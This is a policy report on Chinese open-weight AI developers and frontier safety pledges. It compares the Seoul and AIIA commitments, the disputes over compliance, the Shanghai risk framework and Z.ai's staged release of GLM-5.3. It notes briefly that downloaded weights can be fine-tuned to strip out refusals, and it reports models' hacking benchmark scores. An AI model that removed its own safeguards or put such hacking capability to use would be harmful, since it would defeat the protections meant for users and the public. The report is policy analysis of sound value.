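# Bringing Chinese Open-Weight AI Developers into Frontier Safety Coordination

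## Open-weight models, their Chinese developers and why coordination matters

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The best of these trail the leading US systems by a few months. The developers of those US systems keep the parameters on private servers. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. A safety framework for frontier AI is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Western companies and governments wrote most of the existing frameworks. Frontier safety coordination is the attempt to hold many developers to comparable rules. The Chinese companies matter to this effort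 because they work close to the frontier and because nobody can recall their models after release.

### What publishing the weights changes

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a large language model as an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, called weights, until the model can predict and generate text. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. A company that keeps them private offers the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. A company that publishes the weights posts the files on a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are free to download,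 use and modify. The term requires less disclosure than "open source", since the developer of an open-weight model may disclose nothing about the training data or the training process.

Developers have less control over how a model is used once people can download its weights. A company that serves a model through an API can look at requests, filter answers, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Deleting the files from Hugging Face stops new users from downloading them there, but existing copies still work. Anyone with a copy can also train it further to remove its safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

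Further training can add capability as well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on the last phase of training. Others who have K3's weights may attempt something similar, though few have the hardware to do it at that scale. A test on the day of release therefore measures a model that may differ from the one in use a year later.

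Users run open models on whatever machines they like, so, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, no central source has the full picture of where the models go. The available evidence is indirect: download totals, the number of modified versions that people upload, and traffic on the cloud services that publish their figures. China's industry ministry puts global downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). That total shows how popular the models are, but not who runs them or for what purpose.

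The size of the largest models limits this freedom somewhat. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome, that compression to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still far beyond a home computer. Most people who use the largest open models therefore rent access from a hosting company. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A host can watch for misuse and cut off customers, much as a developer with an API can. But the developer does not run the host, and a government agency or a well-funded group with its own servers can run the model itself.

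### The developers

This report refers often to five companies. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model triggered a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of stock market value by any US company until then. By October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family of models, which come in many sizes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reported that developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen models by March 2026.

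Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and has focused on coding and agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. MiniMax, also known for coding and agent models, has listed its shares in Hong Kong and, according to Luong, raised $619 million there.

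By contrast, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shows that a leading Chinese developer can prosper while keeping its flagship models closed. It offers its Doubao models only through its own apps and cloud service, although Meinhardt and colleagues count it among the large firms that also release some models openly.

There are also many developers besides these five. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, and warned that the leaders could change within months. *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, from The Information, describes three more well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun building their own models. A safety rule would also affect the companies differently. Alibaba has a broad range of models and a cloud business to rely on during a delay. Moonshot and DeepSeek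 each put most of their effort into a single flagship model, so the same delay could hold up the whole company.

### The releases and the gap behind US models

DeepSeek-R1 became known for its reasoning and low cost, but Cloutier and colleagues hold that hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work. Chinese developers then released new models steadily, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July 2025, Z.ai's GLM-5 in February 2026 and later GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both released by August 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which US companies earn their money.

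Releases sped up in the summer. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July and published its weights on 27 July, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. On 13 August, DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that the preview version of V4 Pro scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, while the official version scored 62.7. Anyone who had assessed the preview would have learned little about the official version, even though the two had nearly the same name. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is the strongest open-weight model at the start of December.

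*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights were released. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

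Other measures show longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Comparing countries, it found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

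How far Chinese open-weight models lag behind US models depends heavily on the test. In Moonshot's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents at the command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 问舟 reported that it came first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions. Three to four months is a fair summary of the lag in general ability in late 2026, but the lag may be longer for the capabilities that worry safety researchers most. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK-US study of cyberattack skills, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

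### Why the companies publish their weights

Scarce computing power is the most concrete reason for Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. Three days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its servers, but it still published the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that US export controls have limited the advanced chips Chinese laboratories can buy since 2022, and that a company that cannot serve all its users can let other firms' data centres do so. Chan thinks the chip controls make publishing weights more attractive but do not fully explain the choice.

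Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers at these companies also see open release as a way to gain standing in the global AI community, and that each success puts pressure on rivals. Baidu's chief executive had been among the loudest defenders of closed models in China until the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

Open weights also appeal to foreign customers who do not want to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. A bank in Europe or a ministry in South-East Asia can run Qwen on its own machines without sending data to Alibaba. People's Daily Online makes the same point about users with strict privacy requirements. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that outsiders might not know what is inside such a model or whether it sends data home. Still, a buyer can isolate a local copy from the internet,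 which is impossible with an API.

Developers that publish their weights can still earn money in several ways. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and Alibaba can rent out the cloud computing on which customers run Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this will be profitable in the long run. The Chinese state also encourages openness, partly to spread AI through the economy and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

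These motives are commercial and can change, as Alibaba's record shows. Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API, while Alibaba went on publishing other Qwen models. Lv noted that Qwen3.8 was the first model in the flagship Max tier whose weights the company released. Until then, Alibaba had withheld its best model because that suited its business. This is mildly encouraging for coordination, since at least one company already knows how to keep certain models on its own servers if a rule called for it, though a start-up that lacks the servers would find such a rule harder to follow.

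Developers can release a model's weights and still restrict their use through a licence. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came later under standard licences that allow almost any use. Licence terms matter again for the newest and most expensive models, because a host that sells access to Kimi K3 competes with Moonshot's own API. Moonshot's statement on K3, as Xinhua reported it, permits free use for internal research and for building products for end users. Selling access to the model does not clearly fit either description, which leaves Moonshot room to seek a share of hosts' revenue. Such licences could in principle include safety conditions too. Those conditions would influence a hosting company with a reputation and assets to lose, but would have little effect on an anonymous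 user with a copy of the weights.

### What coordination would consist of

Frontier safety coordination has four main parts. With shared tests, developers would measure the same dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, in comparable ways. Thresholds are the test results at which a developer must take further precautions. Release rules set out those precautions: stronger safeguards, a staged release that gives selected users access before the public, or keeping the weights private. Incident reporting means telling other developers or the authorities when a model causes harm or escapes control. Companies can pledge to do these things, and governments can require them through law, standards or agreements with one another.

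With open weights, nearly all of this has to happen before publication. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own servers for less than two weeks before publishing the weights, so outsiders had only that long to test the models while Moonshot could still hold them back.

One developer's restraint may achieve little if another publishes a similar model. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help with a dangerous task and decides to keep the weights private. If a rival publishes a comparable model three months later, the decision has delayed open access to that capability by only three months. This is a practical worry because rivals are close. DeepSeek and Alibaba published flagships on the same day, and by Raschka's measure the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is only about three months behind the best Chinese one, so restraint by Chinese companies alone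 would also have only a brief effect. The delay from American restraint is harder to estimate. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag is the wrong number to use because some Chinese capability comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the US frontier slowed down, that source would slow too. But Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, takes the narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the top US models as a sign that distillation alone cannot explain Chinese progress. To the extent that this is right, Chinese developers would keep advancing on their own.

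### Chinese bodies that recur

Any shared rule would have to go through Chinese institutions, which differ in what they can compel. The first two below exercise state power directly, while the others work mainly through testing, membership and technical documents.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, which can apply to technology as well as to goods.
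- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry.
- The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is an industry body for which CAICT acts as secretariat. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through it in December 2024.
- TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and it also writes standards for AI safety.

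## Safety pledges signed by Chinese companies

A company pledge is the quickest way to bring a developer under shared safety rules, since it needs no new law or treaty. Chinese developers have had two main pledges available to sign. The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at a summit in May 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) released its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments) in December 2024. The two texts share a good deal of language, but only the Seoul Commitments include risk thresholds and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below them.

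### The Seoul Commitments

Sixteen companies signed at the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the severe risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by criminals. The framework also had to set the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and describe how the company would stay below them. Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. The companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish them before the Paris summit of February 2025.

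Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions. But once a company publishes a threshold, outsiders can compare the company's test results with that threshold.

Signatories of the Seoul commitments also promise to keep checking whether their safeguards work and to add more as needed (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). An open-weight developer cannot do this for downloaded copies, so it would have to judge before release whether risk would stay below its threshold even without the model's refusals. The commitments have no separate clause for this case.

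Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer (2025) writes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit and that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. The UK government later added more companies to the list, most recently in February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, UK government, 2024). Two of them were Chinese, MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company had still not signed in November 2025, according to *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of a regular assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit.

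### The AIIA Commitments, clause by clause

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six commitments that signatories accept as a code of conduct. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why one short document covers measures ranging from testing models to encrypting customer data.

Under Commitment I, which covers organisation, each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, forms a specialist team to assess risks, and manages risk from development through deployment. Companies should also set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Both phrases matter for open-weight models, but the document defines neither. A baseline looks something like a Seoul threshold, except that the company may keep it private and has no specified obligation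 if a model crosses it.

The open-source phrase leaves even more for the company to decide. It could mean adding a warning to the model's documentation or keeping a dangerous model's weights private. Researchers at CAICT, the AIIA's secretariat, later wrote in a report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that open models make misuse easier and that simple back-end safeguards do not suit them.

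Under Commitment II, companies have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) before each release or update. Including updates is sensible, given the gap between the two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But the priorities for large models are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. The clause does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could keep this promise by testing a model thoroughly for hospital use without checking whether it helps someone make a pathogen.

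Commitments III and IV are pledges to secure data and infrastructure. Signatories agree to protect their training data against poisoning (the planting of false or harmful material), encrypt operational data and restrict access to it. They also agree to run penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, and to prepare an emergency response for security incidents, with clear responsibilities and improvements afterwards. Most of these measures protect services that the company runs itself and do little for a copy of the model on someone else's machine. The incident clause doesn't oblige signatories to warn other developers.

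In Commitment V, on transparency, signatories pledge to disclose how they govern safety and what a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits are. They also pledge to warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. This commitment suits open-weight models better than most of the others, because documentation can accompany the files wherever people download them.

Under Commitment VI, companies pledge to study the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI such as robots, and to share their findings publicly. "Uncontrollable elements" is the closest the document comes to mentioning loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

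### Who signed and who is missing

Seventeen companies signed the AIIA Commitments in December 2024. Four were start-ups that develop their own models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent signed too, as did ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others were Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360. The English translation renders some registered names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

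Moonshot AI is the most important company that has not signed. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that also publishes open models, has not signed either. Five more companies had signed by July 2025, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is a leading developer of open-weight models. The total was still 22 when CAICT published its report in January 2026.

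Of the five developers this report follows most closely, Z.ai and MiniMax signed both pledges, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese one, and Moonshot signed neither. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, so its absence leaves a serious gap even in a pledge that covers most of the industry.

### How the two texts differ

Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because the two documents are similar and share identical wording in places. Singer also sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit in November 2023. On this reading, the AIIA Commitments could prepare companies for an international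 agreement, but they leave out the parts of the Seoul commitments that would constrain a release.

| Point | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | AIIA Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes. Each company sets the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. | No. Each company sets its own risk baseline and need not publish it. |
| Duty to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. | None. |
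| Releasing weights | No clause on open release. Companies secure weights they have not released. | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects, left undefined. |
| Testing | Assessment of severe risks from frontier models. | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority for general abilities and commercial uses. |
| Publication | A safety framework, due before the Paris summit of February 2025. | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no deadline. |
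| Data and infrastructure | A minor part of the text. | Two of the six commitments. |
| Checking | No appointed checker. | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no appointed checker. |

If a signatory found that its new model gave real help with making a biological weapon and published the weights anyway, it would clearly breach the Seoul commitments, provided it had set a sensible threshold. Under the AIIA Commitments, the company could reply that it had a safety team, had tested the model and had taken the measures it thought appropriate, and critics would struggle to name a clause it had broken.

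Singer suggests an economic reason for the difference. Beijing wants AI to support growth, and red lines might have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown. If Singer is right, the missing thresholds reflect a policy choice, and better drafting alone would not add them.

### The 2025 Framework and the agent pledges

CAICT presented a revised text with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. This text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), takes its authority from the members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions presented abroad as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes. CAICT leads the work on the framework. The first five commitments are essentially unchanged from the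 earlier version.

In the revised Commitment VI, companies promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is closer to the concerns behind Seoul, but the document does not specify the fields or the scenarios. The people promoting the text had particular dangers in mind but did not include them. At the same event, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, explicitly warned that people might misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Concordia AI reported.

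The revision also dropped the references to agents and robots, as Concordia AI noted, and the phrase about uncontrollable elements. The 2025 text is therefore, if anything, weaker on loss of control, though it is stronger on misuse.

Commitment VII is new and covers international cooperation. Signatories promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety, to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and to provide public education and skills training that narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it. A foreign laboratory or safety institute could cite this commitment when asking a Chinese company to compare test methods, though the company would remain free to refuse. The drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind, because the English version describes self-discipline as a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community",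 while the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society.

Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate AIIA-led commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which does not name the companies or describe the clauses. Soon afterwards, several government agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. The AIIA focused its response on cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests. This could also matter for open-weight models, because cloud providers host them.

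In July 2026 another industry body, the China Internet Association, released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Chinese companies evidently sign pacts readily on immediate issues like personal data. This pact does not cover the release of dangerous models.

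### The dispute over compliance

In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. It also said that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of the domestic commitments, meaning the July 2025 text. A reader's comment under the article called this highly misleading. The commenter said that the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

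The documents mostly support the commenter on the second round. The 2025 Framework has no list of company signatories. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17 on CAICT's website, which does not suggest that any had dropped out. CAICT gives a total of 22 companies for the 2024 commitments and no total for the Framework. The Framework contains seven commitments, one of them new, so "work plan" is a poor description of it, but there is no sign that DeepSeek refused to sign it. DeepSeek's absence from the supposed second round is therefore very weak evidence about its attitude to safety.

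CAICT states that 18 companies disclosed their safety practices in July 2025, covering matters such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, but its report does not name them. If all 18 were among the 22 signatories, at most four signatories did not disclose, so at least 13 of the original 17 did. DeepSeek was probably one of the 18, as the commenter says, but CAICT's totals cannot confirm it.

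The disclosures reveal little. CAICT's website summarised 43 practices, which Concordia AI judged "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies. If each practice came from a single company, companies averaged fewer than three each across six commitments. A company can take part in such an exercise without telling outsiders which dangerous capabilities it tests for.

CAICT's report gives some more specific examples, though it does not tie them to the pledge. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that looks for weaknesses in the software that AI systems run on, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform. The report's examples on frontier risk are foreign. To illustrate how a developer might decide which dangers to accept, it describes OpenAI's framework, which has risk levels for cyberattacks and for chemical,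 biological and nuclear weapons. The same passage mentions Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. The report describes no safety practices at DeepSeek. I think these examples fairly indicate where Chinese company practice was strongest at the start of 2026, since CAICT had every reason to show its signatories at their best.

In October, AI Frontiers wrote that no Chinese signatory had complied with the Seoul pledge. A month later, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai as having published a safety framework, with implementation in progress. Z.ai may have published the framework in between, or the two organizations may have applied different standards. The institute also relied partly on what companies told it. Even if its listing is accurate, Z.ai had only partly fulfilled the pledge. If AI Frontiers was also right, the framework came at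 least eight months after the deadline.

Most of the Chinese companies answered CAICT's request, so it is wrong, or at least an exaggeration, to say that they ignored their domestic pledge. The claim that they had not done what the Seoul commitments required was close to the truth in late 2025. Their domestic disclosures would not have met the Seoul commitments anyway, because the domestic pledge never required thresholds.

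### Who checks and what a breach costs

Nobody is formally responsible for checking either pledge. Under the Seoul pledge, companies publish frameworks and outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute grade them. In China, CAICT is the natural body to do the checking, since it collected the disclosures and also runs a safety testing programme. When CAICT released the Framework, it promised to follow up with disclosure and "test verification". In its January 2026 report, CAICT still described testing as a future way to verify companies' disclosures, and acknowledged that the industry has not agreed on what to test or how.

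CAICT has some of the tools needed to check the pledges. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the test categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. Concordia AI noted that CAICT has usually published results without company names. Companies take part by invitation and register themselves, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A customer or a foreign government therefore cannot use the results to tell whether a particular signatory has kept its pledges.

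CAICT would also be in an awkward position judging whether the companies comply, because it drafted the commitments, recruits the signatories and promotes the results abroad. A critical verdict on a national champion would embarrass the programme as well as the company. Publishing each company's results by name, or letting a second institution repeat the tests, would help.

Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the AIIA Commitments set a penalty for violations. A company that breaks the Seoul Commitments risks bad publicity and perhaps some distrust from governments and customers. The AIIA Commitments contain no procedure for removing a signatory. Up to four signatories apparently disclosed nothing in July 2025, and CAICT did not publicly name them.

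The stronger argument for the Chinese pledge is that the state backs it. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the AIIA. Singer argues that this gives the promises particular weight because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. As a precedent, Singer cites the recommendations and self-discipline pledge that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced in 2019 and 2020. These became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a pledge to become law has a reason to prepare early, and perhaps to stay on good terms with the people drafting it.

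CAICT and the AIIA have close links to government ministries. People affiliated with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, CAICT and the AIIA wrote CAICT's governance report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. At the AIIA's plenary meeting in February 2026, a ministry official listed stronger industry self-regulation as one of four priorities. But most of the agenda concerned chips, industrial models and the use of AI in manufacturing, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), written for a European standards project. Officials who want factories to adopt AI quickly may press companies hard on reliability and data security but very little on whether to withhold a model's weights.

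The response to CAICT's request suggests that state backing helps get companies to participate. CAICT began collecting safety practices in March 2025, and 18 companies had contributed by July, when AI Frontiers could find no Chinese signatory that had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The comparison overstates the domestic pledge's success, though, because a short description of a safety team is much easier to produce than a framework with thresholds.

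Moonshot's record is better evidence of the limits of state backing. The company became China's leading open-weight developer without signing the pledge, and it has faced no visible penalty. If the ministry regarded the pledge as a condition of doing business, Moonshot would surely have signed. State backing probably makes companies more likely to respond to CAICT's requests, and parts of the text more likely to become binding later. It has not made the current text stricter, and neither precedent concerned publishing a model's weights.

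### The record of Western signatories

Western companies have not kept their pledges especially well either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023, using only the companies' public disclosures. The average company earned about half of the available points. AI Frontiers, which was critical of the Chinese signatories, also described worldwide compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy".

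All five US companies in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 assessment had published safety frameworks. Two said they had largely implemented theirs, one was still doing so, and the institute could not tell whether the other two had. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the companies had since published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision.

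The Western record is better mainly because more of it is public. An outsider can ask whether an American company followed its own framework for a particular model. Wang and colleagues could similarly check the White House pledges promise by promise. The 43 summaries are too general for anyone to do this for DeepSeek. The timing of the fuller US frameworks also suggests that pledges work best when a law is on the way, which fits the Chinese precedent on algorithms and deepfakes.

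The Western example on halting has become less helpful. Anthropic, an original Seoul signatory with one of the more detailed frameworks, gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of that framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the changes. A Chinese developer asked to accept a duty to halt can now reply that a leading American company found its own version too great a disadvantage to keep while rivals carried on, and it would be hard to call that reply unreasonable.

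## Safety work before release and what outside tests found

Neither pledge assigns anyone to check what a company does before it publishes a model, so the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements and from outside testers. In the second half of 2026, two Chinese developers changed an open-weight release because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Both acted on their own measurements. Outside testers have found weak safeguards and fast-growing ability, but there is no clear case of their results delaying or changing a release.

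### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from researchers, not from any of the five companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains open models, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider risks to society, and sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

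Each of these dangers has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an outcome the authors consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it normally while continuing to monitor it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

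Evaluators assess a model's risk by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. A model that can write attack code is less worrying inside a restricted company tool than on the open internet. The developer of an open-weight model can't choose where it is used or who uses it, so the assessment depends almost entirely on capability.

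The yellow zone is awkward for these developers because they can control deployment only until they publish the weights. Under a strict reading, a company would have to keep a model with a yellow result on its own servers until further work brought it back into the green zone. Stronger refusals would not be enough, since users can remove them by fine-tuning the model.

When the framework came out, the laboratory tested a range of models and found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The framework is voluntary, and developers still kept publishing weights. The results are now far too old to be evidence about current models.

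### What the companies have published

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This contradicts the institute's November 2025 listing, which credited Z.ai with one. The later finding is probably right, because The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also reports that Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, which came out later in June. If so, Z.ai has not kept the central promise of the Seoul Commitments. The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

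The companies publish some relevant information. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions, and noted that it has safety staff in both the Qwen team and a separate security team. They also wrote that Z.ai has some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.

Z.ai also publishes scores for dangerous capabilities, though it presents them as achievements. Its model card *GLM-5.3* advertises the model as the best available at finding software vulnerabilities on the CyberGym test, where it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but below the two strongest American models in the comparison, which scored 76.5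 and 78.0. The card contains no results on safeguards and doesn't give a score at which Z.ai would have kept the weights private. These scores are a useful measure of capability, but a safety framework would also need a rule for acting on them.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model card, Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last phase of training.

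During those two weeks, vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.ai, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The same article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's restriction ended once anyone could download the model's files.

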